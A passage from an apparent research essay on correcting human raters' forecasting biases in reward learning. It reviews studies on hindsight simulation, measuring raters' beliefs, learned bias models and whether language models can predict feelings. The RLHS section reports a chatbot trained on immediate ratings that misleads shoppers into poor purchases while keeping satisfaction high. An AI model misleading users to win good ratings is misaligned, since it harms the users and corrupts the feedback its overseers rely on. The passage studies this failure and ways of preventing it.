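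According to the grant summary, people believed that reports from friends would be more useful than reports from strangers, but the two kinds of report were equally useful. This makes similarity look less important, which is encouraging for a developer who has to rely on strangers. However, friends and strangers within one student population may differ little from each other.

Surveys can also mislead because of who is available to answer them. Barkan cites a report by Kolata that many healthy Americans say they do not want to die in a hospital or nursing home, while 90 per cent of dying patients preferred dying there to being cared for by their families. Most of those patients were already in hospital. Some healthy people may well be wrong about what they will want, but patients who strongly preferred to be at home had probably gone home and so were not asked. Surveys of wheelchair users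 could similarly miss people who are too ill or unhappy to take part.

Barkan also describes an argument about two equally effective cancer drugs. Patients preferred to take one of them for thirty days without a break, while doctors thought it inhumane to give patients no rest. The patients knew what the treatment felt like, so their preference seems the better guide, but the account of it came from a sales representative for that drug. A developer who collects reports from others has to check who gathered them and why.

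If the reports are good, the developer could also show them to raters and let them revise their answers, but raters may give the reports too little weight. In the speed-dating study, both the participants and independent judges believed that the profile would produce better predictions than another woman's rating. A rater who reads that most wheelchair users are fairly satisfied with their lives might likewise pay more attention to the description of the wheelchair than to the report. Exercises such as the self-affirmation questionnaire mentioned in the grant summary may help people forecast better, but most raters would not look for such help.

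### Feedback after the consequences

The developer can ask for the rating after the rater has seen what happens, which avoids the need to correct a forecast. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this with simulated consequences to train assistants that give advice. A user who rates advice immediately has to predict whether it will turn out well, so an AI system can earn a high rating by making her too optimistic.

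Liang and colleagues distinguish between two ways of averaging the same utility:

foresight value = average utility over what the rater believes about the world

hindsight value = average utility over what the simulator predicts about the world

The rater's beliefs may depend on what the assistant told her. If the simulator never sees the conversation, its predictions may still be inaccurate, but the assistant cannot influence them and so gains nothing by misleading the rater.

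The main experiments simulated a shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three options. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer could not. Her utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. If it had the feature, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

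A large language model simulated the customers and raters during training and predicted whether each purchase would meet the customer's need. It compared pairs of conversations either immediately or, for hindsight feedback, after being given the predicted outcome. In one set of tests, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' actual utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. Replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model reduced utility only to 0.12.

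Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person was given a requirement, made one purchasing decision, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
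| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost the same for both chatbots, so they did not reveal that one of them was misleading its customers. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be chance variation among participants. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios, so the size of the differences in other scenarios is less certain.

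In a separate check of the simulated raters, the model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios tested. With only ten scenarios, this result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75 per cent.

Hindsight did not remove every incentive to mislead, because customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one example, the chatbot recommended an expensive dishwasher without mentioning the other dishwashers, and the customer was satisfied because she did not know what she had missed. A rater who sees only the simulated outcome of the future she chose would have the same problem.

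The experiment corrected false beliefs about facts, and the researchers could recognise an error because they had assigned the customers' values. Nobody had to predict how owning the television would feel. A rater imagining her old age could learn from a simulator that she will see her friends most days and need help with shopping, but she would still have to imagine how that feels, so her impact bias could remain. If the simulator also predicted that she will be fairly satisfied, that prediction would have to come from the reports of real people, and her hindsight would be no more reliable than those reports. Either way, the developer has to assume that a judgement made after the consequences deserves more weight than one made before.

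Long futures also require long simulations. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a simulation that stops after N steps can misjudge the difference between two options:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor per step. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.95 and the reward in any year can vary by up to 1 point. The two options could differ by at most 20 points in total. If the simulation stops after ten years, the estimated difference could be off by up to 11.4 points, and if it stops after forty years, by up to 2.4. The formula covers only the error from the years left out, and it holds only if the simulation is right about the others.

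Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the simulation to individual users, since the same outcome can suit one person and not another. Later work has made some progress on simulating individuals, though apparently not on predicting their feelings. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) starts with a written description of a user, based on a real conversation. Several language models each use the description to act out the conversation again. Other models compare the results with the original, explain what the simulated user got wrong, and improve the description accordingly. This works because a real conversation exists for comparison, whereas a developer who simulates a rater at age seventy has no record of what she will say then.

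### Measuring beliefs separately

A rating combines what a person values with what she believes will happen. Developers usually collect only the rating, but they could also ask about the beliefs behind it. Two recent experiments changed people's beliefs to see whether their ratings changed too.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied people's beliefs about the ability of the AI system being trained. A rater who prefers a car to take a fast road along a cliff may not mind the risk, or may believe that the car is a very good driver. One group of participants watched a video of a car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched no video. All three groups then compared fast and cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips.

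After excluding inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than one who had seen good driving about 66 per cent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

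Participants who had seen the crash also wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, so the video probably changed their beliefs. But it may also have made them care more about safety in general. The researchers did not test whether the participants whose beliefs changed most also changed their ratings most.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, came closer to doing so. Their 211 participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie past several holes. The goal was the same for everyone, but a random half read that the ground was stable and the other half read that it was slippery. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a path near the edge. This rating measured their belief separately from their feedback, which they gave by choosing between routes, correcting routes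 and placing obstacles. They never saw Elfie walk, so they could not learn from the result.

People who thought the ground was slippery steered Elfie further from the holes in all three kinds of feedback. In a standard reward model, this would have shown up as a preference for long routes. On maps that looked grassy, the instructions shifted feedback by about 1.07 standard deviations, of which an estimated 0.59 passed through the measured belief. On maps that looked icy, the figures were 0.99 and 0.33.

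The measured belief accounted for between a third and slightly more than half of the effect. A single question with five possible answers measures belief crudely, so belief may also explain some of the remainder. Some participants may also have done what the instructions seemed to call for. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs, so the estimated link between belief and feedback could partly reflect other differences between people. They do not propose a correction.

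A developer could adapt this design to B. She asks raters how much they expect B to lower their satisfaction and, separately, how good or bad they consider B overall. A random half first read what people living in B report. She then fits a simple formula:

rating = w × expected effect on satisfaction + v

The weight w measures how much the rating depends on expected satisfaction, and v is everything else the rater cares about. Suppose raters without the information expect a drop of 6 points and rate B at −6, while informed raters expect a drop of 3.

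If the informed raters rate B at −3, w is 1 and v is 0. The original rating depended entirely on a mistaken forecast, and B is better than A, which is worth −4. If they rate B at −4.5, w is 0.5 and v is −3. They accept that they would feel better than they had thought but still object to B for other reasons, perhaps because they value walking for its own sake, so A is better. Applying a κ of 2 to the original rating would have given −3 in both cases, which would rank B above A in the second case even though the informed raters prefer A.

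Measuring the belief also protects the estimate of w when raters do not trust the information. If the informed raters expect a drop of 4.5 points and rate B at −5.25, w is still 0.5, and the developer can calculate the rating they would give if they expected a drop of 3. She has to assume that v contains only values. If raters also wrongly believe that wheelchair users cannot travel, that error is part of v, and she will not find it unless she asks about that belief too.

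Another way to learn people's beliefs is to watch them act. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies simulated users who misunderstand what their controls do. Its algorithm first learns the users' mistaken picture of the controls, then uses it to interpret their behaviour. This method inferred the users' rewards accurately where standard methods got them wrong. To separate beliefs from goals, however, a developer needs some tasks in which she already knows the goals, and it is hard to think of such a task for someone imagining old age.

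Developers could also record raters' response times and eye movements. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that in a perceptual task these contained information about the gap between two options that the answers alone did not. Raters who are split evenly between two futures may be indifferent, or they may find the descriptions hard to compare, and slow answers could help to tell which. This would improve estimates of the rationality parameter β but not of κ, because a rater who is certain that a wheelchair would ruin her life will answer quickly whether or not she is right.

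### Futures that nobody has lived in

Nobody has experienced some of the futures that raters might judge, such as a life that lasts 150 years in good health. The developer therefore has nobody to ask about such a life, and she cannot follow anyone until they reach that age. She can still test whether raters' answers depend on how tired they are today, and she can ask what they expect such a life to feel like. But she has no reports to check their expectations against, so she cannot estimate κ.

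She could divide the future into parts that people have experienced, such as outliving one's friends or starting a new career late in life. People have reported what each part is like, but to combine their reports she has to assume how the effects add up. Reports of losing friends at eighty may be poor evidence of what it would be like to lose a third generation of friends at 140.

The remaining option is simulation, but a simulator trained on human writing will have learned from many forecasts as well as reports of actual experience, and it may repeat the forecasters' mistakes. If it exaggerates the boredom of a very long life as much as the raters do, the raters will see their fears come true in the simulation and give the same ratings afterwards. The developer could easily take this agreement as evidence that the original ratings were right.

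## Letting a model learn or detect the errors

A developer who cannot state κ or α for her raters could have a machine-learning model work out the errors instead. The model might learn how people turn their values into behaviour, learn to infer values directly from behaviour, or pick out individual answers that look biased. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any behaviour fits any reward function applies to all three methods, so each still needs a normative assumption. That assumption is easier to overlook because nobody writes it down as a formula.

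### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. A developer who knew that people underestimate how long tasks take could allow for this. But Shah and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every human bias, so they tried to have a neural network learn the planner from examples.

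The examples came from simulated people walking around small maps. Seven squares on each map carried a reward or a penalty, and a step sometimes went sideways by accident. The researchers programmed five kinds of biased people. Naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters behaved like the agents in Evans and colleagues' study. Myopic people saw only nearby rewards. Overconfident people underestimated the risk of a sideways step, and underconfident people overestimated it. The researchers also included an unbiased person, and they made a second version of all six that also made random mistakes, for twelve kinds of people in all.

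The network takes a map and its rewards and predicts what the person will do. To infer the rewards on a new map after training, the researchers kept the network fixed, guessed the rewards, and adjusted the guess until the predicted behaviour matched what the person did.

They trained the network with two algorithms, one of which uses tasks whose rewards are known. The network trained on 7,000 examples of behaviour together with the true rewards, learned how the person plans, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more examples. This assumes the researcher already knows what the person wants in some tasks, and that the person plans the same way in the others.

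The other algorithm uses no known rewards and assumes that people are close to rational. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner. They then used the network to guess the rewards behind 8,000 examples of biased behaviour, and adjusted the network and the guessed rewards together to fit that behaviour better.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning the best route using the rewards it inferred, then measuring the true reward collected on that route as a percentage of the maximum.

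| Method | Average over twelve kinds of people |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, near-rational start | 86.4% |
| Planner assumed to make only random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Planner assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, no near-rational start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both of the usual assumptions. In the last row, the same training without the initial assumption that people are nearly rational recovered almost none of the reward, even though it predicted behaviour better. On new maps, it predicted 72 per cent of the unbiased person's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version with that assumption. This supports Christiano's claim that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard.

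Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because a neural network only approximates planning, which reduces the reward recovered. For the unbiased person, an exact calculation that assumed rationality recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 per cent. The researchers concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know.

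Shah and colleagues' full results look more mixed. The exact calculation beat both learned planners for all six kinds of people who made no random mistakes, including the biased ones. It recovered 71.9 per cent on average across all kinds, but only about 9 per cent for two of the six kinds who did make random mistakes, and real raters make plenty of them. The more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they tested no real people and assumed that a person has the same bias in every task.

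Neither algorithm would do much to correct the values of futures A and B. Starting with a near-rational planner amounts to starting with κ at 1. Values of −4 and −6 then fit the raters' choices perfectly, so further training would not correct them. Under projection bias, the ratings contain more evidence of the error. Fixed values cannot explain a rating that changes with the rater's hunger or sore knee, so training would move the planner away from rationality.

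To use known rewards, the developer would need futures whose value she knows, such as events that people rated beforehand and later lived through. She would also have to assume that raters exaggerate B as much as they exaggerate those events. This may be false, because κ rose with the stakes even between £1 and £10.

### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards from new behaviour without using a planner. The training data for each task contain recordings of what someone did and a separate sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. These situations need not appear in the recordings. The network uses the recordings to identify the task and learns what that task rewards from the labelled situations.

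Many reward functions may be compatible with the same behaviour. With enough data, the network's output provably approaches their average, weighted by how probable each one is given that behaviour. Maximising this average gives the highest expected reward possible for a system that sees only the behaviour. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best fit and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

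Suppose that raters forecast a value of −6 for many futures in the training data. Half of these futures turned out to be worth −3 and half −6, and nothing in the ratings or descriptions distinguished them. The network would then score B at −4.5. This is the best guess available, but the developer could not tell from it which kind of future B is, and a system that compared this score with A's true value of −4 would choose A.

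Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 tasks, 100 recordings per task and 10,000 labelled situations per task. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the recordings only showed it reaching towards the goal. The researchers trained a new policy on the inferred rewards and scored it from 0 (no closer to the goal than at the start) to 1 (at the goal). It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true rewards. Imitation learning methods scored 0 or less.

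In other tests, the arm reached for the wrong place, such as a mirror image of the goal. The method worked better with these errors, however large, than with heavy random noise, because a consistent error can be reversed. Impact bias could also be reversed if raters exaggerated every future by a constant κ. On the maps from Shah and colleagues' study, the method came close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of people and matched or beat the known-reward algorithm for each.

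Performance depends heavily on the amount of data. In a version of the pick-up task with misleading recordings, the score was 0.78 with the full data but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task. For the simpler task of reaching a goal, it fell from 0.93 to 0.50. A developer could recruit thousands of raters, but each kind of future probably counts as one task, and psychologists have followed people through perhaps a few dozen kinds of event. Life decades ahead would also be a large gap in the labelled situations. In the experiments, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks in such gaps, and the policy moved toward them.

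The requirement that new behaviour resemble the training examples is also hard to meet. Suppose raters exaggerated every event in the training data by a factor of κ = 1.25. The network would learn to shrink every forecast by a fifth, which puts A at −3.2 and B at −4.8. It would still rank A above B, however much raters had exaggerated B. The network could reverse the order only if its training examples included futures like B and showed that raters exaggerate those more.

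In all these tests, a simulator supplied the true rewards and the researchers scripted the behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues describe settings where the rewards must be estimated as an important open problem. For imagined futures, the obvious labels are reports from people who have lived through them. This again assumes that a later report is the right standard for an earlier forecast, and a developer may overlook that choice once the reports are labelled "reward" in the data.

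### Having a language model flag biased answers

A developer without any outcomes to train on might ask a language model which answers look biased, since it has read a great deal of psychology. Horter and colleagues tested this idea. For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter then depends on D:

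β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues set k at 30 and θ at 0.40. An answer with a D of 0.3 then gets a β of logistic(3), or about 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets logistic(−3), or about 0.05. The reward model learns from the comparisons as usual, except that each has its own β.

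Suppose four raters answer the same question. Three choose a biased answer, with a D of 0.5, and one chooses the sound answer, with a D of 0.3. With β fixed at 1, the best fit scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. With the judge's values, it scores the sound answer about 2.6 points higher, because the three biased choices hardly count.

The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The Linda problem, a classic example of such questions, describes a woman with a keen interest in social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers kept only the least biased and most biased answers to each question. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. They trained reward models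 on these labels, used them to train a language model, and tested it on 2,900 new questions.

Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time. The table shows the rate after training, including in runs with other proportions of biased labels.

| Biased labels per sound label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
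| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, because using the same β for every comparison cannot change which answer the majority favours. A second language model improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent with the judge. On a smaller set of 205 questions, the gain over the untrained model was 8.3 points, which was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

The gains depended on the judge's accuracy, which varied from bias to bias. Overall, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2 per cent of the time. For the 21 biases on which it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, the trained model gave the sound answer at least 80 percentage points more often than the model with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that these near-random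 judgements did no harm, but the model with a fixed β was right only 1.8 per cent of the time overall, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

The researchers also checked the judge against 20 labelled examples for each bias, and reversed its scores if it consistently pointed to the wrong answer. They chose k and θ by how well the results separated sound answers from biased ones. Across 29 biases, that makes 580 labelled examples, few enough for a developer to collect if the questions have right answers. Ratings of imagined futures don't come with such labels. If the judge flagged everyone who preferred A to B, the developer could not tell whether to accept its verdict or reverse it.

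Another result makes the method harder to apply to imagined futures. On the smaller set of questions, Horter and colleagues tried a version in which β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, and not on which answer the rater chose. The model then gave the sound answer 9.4 per cent of the time, no better than the 9.9 per cent with a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer, the figure was 54.6 per cent. Most of what psychologists know about imagined futures helps identify which questions provoke a bias, not which answers are biased. For example, they can warn that raters tend to exaggerate the effects of a disability. But a rater who prefers A to B is mistaken only if κ for B is above 1.5, so a judge that has the warning but not the value of κ cannot determine which answer is biased.

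Even a perfect judge would not produce the right values, because lowering β discards a rating, whereas a correction would move it. Suppose B is better than A by 1 point and the judge correctly flags the 88 per cent of raters who chose A. If it gives their answers a D of 0.5 and the other raters' answers a D of 0.3, the reward model puts B ahead by about 1.5 points. If the judge is more confident, with values of 0.6 and 0.2, B's lead grows to about 4.7 points. The lead depends on the judge's confidence, not on how much the raters exaggerated. An error model with the right κ would recover the 1-point lead from the same choices. If every rater had chosen A, the reward model would have almost nothing to learn from once the judge had flagged them all.

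The normative assumption here is whatever the answer key and the judge count as bias. Horter and colleagues defend it by saying that they reinterpret answers only where long-running experiments have found people less rational. The laws of probability determine the correct answer to the Linda problem, but not how much a person should mind using a wheelchair.

A more advanced language model may not be a better judge for this task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, and one got all ten right. On questions about preferences, however, their answers were more like people's, including some that are irrational by the standard of expected utility. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the pattern may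 have changed. But rating an imagined future involves both beliefs and preferences, and skill at belief questions such as the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model can spot an exaggerated fear of old age.

### Whether language models can stand in for human feelings

A judge can recognise an exaggerated forecast only if it knows roughly how the future would feel. Some recent studies have asked language models about feelings directly. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave ten models the gambling task that Charpentier and colleagues had given to people. The models rated how each outcome would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

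The human volunteers felt equal gains and losses equally strongly, but eight of the nine models trained to follow instructions rated gains as stronger than equal losses. The ninth did so only for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. The tenth model, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry, although Marks and Vollberg treat that result as preliminary because it comes from an earlier dataset. One explanation they suggest is that models may pick up the asymmetry from human writing, where positive words are more common than negative ones.

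The ratings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. In fuller tests of two models, putting each outcome in a separate prompt gave fitted curves with exponents between about 0.16 and 0.20, so a £10 gain rated only about 1.5 times as high as a £1 gain. When the models rated all the outcomes together, the curves became almost straight, and the £10 gain rated between 9 and 10 times as high. People fell in between. Charpentier and colleagues' exponents imply that volunteers expected the £10 gain to feel 3.3 times as strong as the £1 gain and then found it 2.7 times as strong. In the joint ratings, the extra weight on gains disappeared for one model and became extra weight on losses for the other. Rating the outcomes together also changed the answer format, but the curves still straightened partly when the models rated one outcome at a time with their earlier ratings in view.

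A developer who took κ from such ratings would get a different value depending on whether she listed the futures together or separately. Marks and Vollberg conclude that where the ratings differ from the human pattern, they are unreliable proxies for people's forecasts. However, the researchers asked the models to answer for themselves, and they name predicting a user's feelings as a question for further work. A model might give odd answers about its own supposed feelings and still predict other people's well.

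Studies that come closer to asking for such predictions are not encouraging, though most used models that are now old or small. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. According to its preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), each of four models read a short description of a person, including age, job, health and sense of freedom, and estimated the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The models reproduced some broad patterns but did worse than conventional statistical models and made their largest errors in underrepresented settings. Further experiments indicated that the language models relied on associations between words. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that language models are not valid substitutes for asking people.

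This task should have been easier than forecasting, because each person was already living the life described. The result is also a problem for a developer who wants to know how a disability would change someone's satisfaction. A model that relies on word associations may rate life with a wheelchair low because people write gloomily about wheelchairs, and many of them have never used one.

Other studies found errors in various directions:

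- Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4 was too optimistic when it forecast what would happen to individual people. The optimism diminished when they presented the same data as being about something other than people.
- In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models reported more negative emotion than people did after an unfair division of money. Like the models in the gambling task, they were answering for themselves.
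- *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes an exchange in which a language model misread an instruction and the user became furious. Asked how the user had probably felt, models recognised this in 13 of 40 sessions and otherwise mostly predicted mild unease. GPT-5.2 was right in all four of its sessions, so stronger models may do better, but this is one exchange with one person.

With errors this varied, a developer could not fix a language model's forecasts by applying a stretch factor to them.

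*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health programmes, compared how well language models and human raters predicted the behaviour of people described in short scenarios. The models' predictions were about as useful as the raters', and both differed from how people really behaved. The researchers attribute the remaining error to the gap between imagining a behaviour and carrying it out, not to a weakness specific to language models. The study concerns actions, not feelings, but it suggests that a model reading a scenario may make the same mistakes as a person reading it.

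The closest test of forecasting comes from a 2026 competition in which teams used people's writing to predict changes in the writers' emotions. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), by one of the teams, reports that language models were very good at judging how pleasant and how intense a writer's present feelings were, but that the text added little to predictions of how those feelings would change over a short period. The record of the person's recent feelings was more useful, but a developer who asks about life at seventy has only the text.

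## What a wrong correction costs and how to test one

A developer can't yet learn from psychologists or language models how much raters exaggerate a future that is decades away, so any κ she uses will be partly a guess. Whether she should use it depends on how much she would lose if the guess is wrong.

In the running example, A is worth −4, while B is worth −3 if its κ is 2 and −6 if the raters were right.

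| Policy | Choice | Loss if κ is 2 | Loss if κ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | A | 1 | 0 |
| Correction with κ = 2 | B | 0 | 2 |
| Correction with the true κ | Whichever is better | 0 | 0 |

If the bias is real with probability p, a developer who makes no correction loses p points on average. If she corrects with a κ of 2, she loses 2(1 − p) on average. The correction therefore lowers her expected loss only if p is above two-thirds, so a developer who thinks the bias is only slightly more likely than not can expect to lose less by leaving the ratings alone.

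The threshold depends on the values at stake:

correct if p > loss from a false correction / (loss from a false correction + loss from a missed bias)

If A were worth −5, failing to correct a real bias would lose 2 points and correcting an imaginary one would lose 1, so the threshold for correcting would fall to one-third. So the same evidence about κ can justify correcting one comparison but not another.

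More evidence about κ is most valuable near the threshold. When p is two-thirds, both policies lose two-thirds of a point on average, and learning the true κ would eliminate that loss. When p is 0.95, the correction loses only 0.1 points on average, so further research could reduce the loss only slightly.

A correction can also use the wrong κ and still lead to the right choice. If the true κ is 2, any assumed κ above 1.5 puts B ahead of A. A developer who assumed a κ of 4 would still correctly choose B, but she would score it at −1.5. If someone later added a third future worth −2, she would wrongly prefer B and lose a point.

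### How far off κ and α can be

A reward model may score futures for many later decisions, so the error in each score matters as well as the choice between A and B. Suppose the true κ is 1.25 and a change would lower someone's satisfaction by 4 points, but she forecasts a drop of 5, which is 1 point too large. If the developer assumes a κ of 1.67, the corrected forecast is a drop of 3, which is 1 point too small. Any assumed κ between 1 and 1.67 brings the score closer to the truth, and any higher value makes it less accurate than no correction would.

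| True κ | Assumed κ that improves the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 1.06 | Between 1 and 1.13 |
| 1.25 | Between 1 and 1.67 |
| 1.5 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 2 or more | Anything above 1 |

The smaller the bias, the less room there is for error in correcting it, and if there is no bias (κ = 1), any correction makes the model worse. The laboratory estimates of κ for money and for accepted offers were mostly below 1.3, in the part of the table where a developer can easily overcorrect.

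Correcting for impact bias does better than assuming that people choose optimally only inside the ranges in the table. If the true κ is 1.06 and the developer assumes 2, she replaces a 6 per cent overestimate with a 47 per cent underestimate. Rohin Shah is more optimistic about modelling human biases in general. In a note introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, he suggests that a hand-written model of them will probably be inaccurate but will still do better than assuming optimal choice.

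A developer who is unsure of κ can reasonably hedge with a weaker correction. Suppose the developer considers κ values of 1 and 1.5 equally likely for a forecast of −6, so the future is worth either −6 or −4. A score of −5 would be off by 1 point, whereas a score of −6 or −4 could be off by 2. A κ of 1.2 produces the score of −5, and it is slightly below 1.25, the average of the two candidates.

Even the right κ can put futures in the wrong order if the developer applies it to only some of them. Suppose life with a disability is worth −4.4, a lonely life is worth −4, and raters exaggerate both by a factor of 1.25. They forecast −5.5 and −5, which correctly ranks disability as worse. A developer who has a κ for disability but none for loneliness would correct the first score to −4.4 and leave the second at −5. Each score is now at least as accurate as before, but loneliness wrongly ranks as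 worse. This could easily happen, because researchers have studied some kinds of event much more than others.

Correcting for projection bias is more sensitive to a wrong assumption. In the earlier example, a rater valued a future at −6 under her present tastes and forecast that she would later value it at −3. With the true α of 0.4, its value under her future tastes was −1. The next table shows the results for other assumed values of α.

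| Assumed α | Value under future tastes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | −3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −2.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | +1.5 | 2.5 |

Assuming an α of 0.6 makes a mildly bad future score as good, which is a larger error than making no correction. Dividing by a positive κ can never change a score's sign. Overestimating α by 0.2 also produces twice the error of underestimating it by 0.2, because the formula divides by 1 − α, which shrinks as the assumed α rises. A developer who is unsure of α should therefore choose a value towards the low end of her range.

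### Research on wrong error models

These calculations assume that the formula is right and only the number is wrong. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have studied what happens when the whole error model may be wrong.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with many kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. In their main experiment, a simulated person moved around a small random environment with 64 possible reward functions, and the researchers calculated the probability of the true one given her behaviour. When the inference used the correct model of the bias, people with every bias except the modelled form of loss aversion revealed more about their rewards than rational people did, at least at some strength of the bias.

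One of their driving simulations shows why. A driver merges into traffic, and the observer has to work out which of four reward functions she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake the car in front, but only if she cares a lot about speed. Watching her gives the observer about as much information as narrowing the four candidates to two.

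A known κ above 1 can help in a similar way because correcting for it reduces random error, whereas correcting for projection bias increases that error.

Chan and colleagues got much worse results when they used the wrong model. Treating biased people as rational apart from random mistakes sometimes gave worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still beat the random-mistakes model in many cases, as did a model of one kind of short-sightedness applied to another. This is encouraging for a developer who has the right formula and a rough κ. But the researchers simulated all of the people, and they say that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

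They used simulations because testing an inference on real people requires knowing what those people truly value. If a researcher asks them, their answers may contain the same biases, and she could conclude that a faulty method works. The same problem arises with imagined futures.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can differ arbitrarily little from the assumed model, and the squared error in the reward can still be more than half the largest possible. Their proof uses a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else, a coincidence they consider unlikely.

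They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference in behaviour

The difference in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. The bound requires both the person and the assumed model to be "strongly log-concave". Roughly, this means that an action must keep becoming less likely as the reward parameter moves away from the value that best explains it, and c sets how fast. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. In the logistic formula, c is largest when raters split evenly and close to zero when they nearly all agree, so the bound is loose for one-sided comparisons such as B against life today.

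To test this on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected data from ten people playing a computer game in which they land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad, the unknown reward. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation of human play. However, each step brought the model closer to the behaviour they were trying to explain, and a developer revising an error model cannot be sure that her changes will do the same.

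The bound is also hard to use because it compares the person's choices with the model's predictions at the person's true rewards. If B is worth −3, a model without bias predicts that 27 per cent of raters will choose A, when in fact 88 per cent do, so the bound allows a large error. But the developer does not know that B is worth −3. She fits the model to the choices, gets a value of −6, and sees a perfect match. She could measure the difference at the true rewards only with raters whose true values she already knew.

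### Which mistakes are harmless

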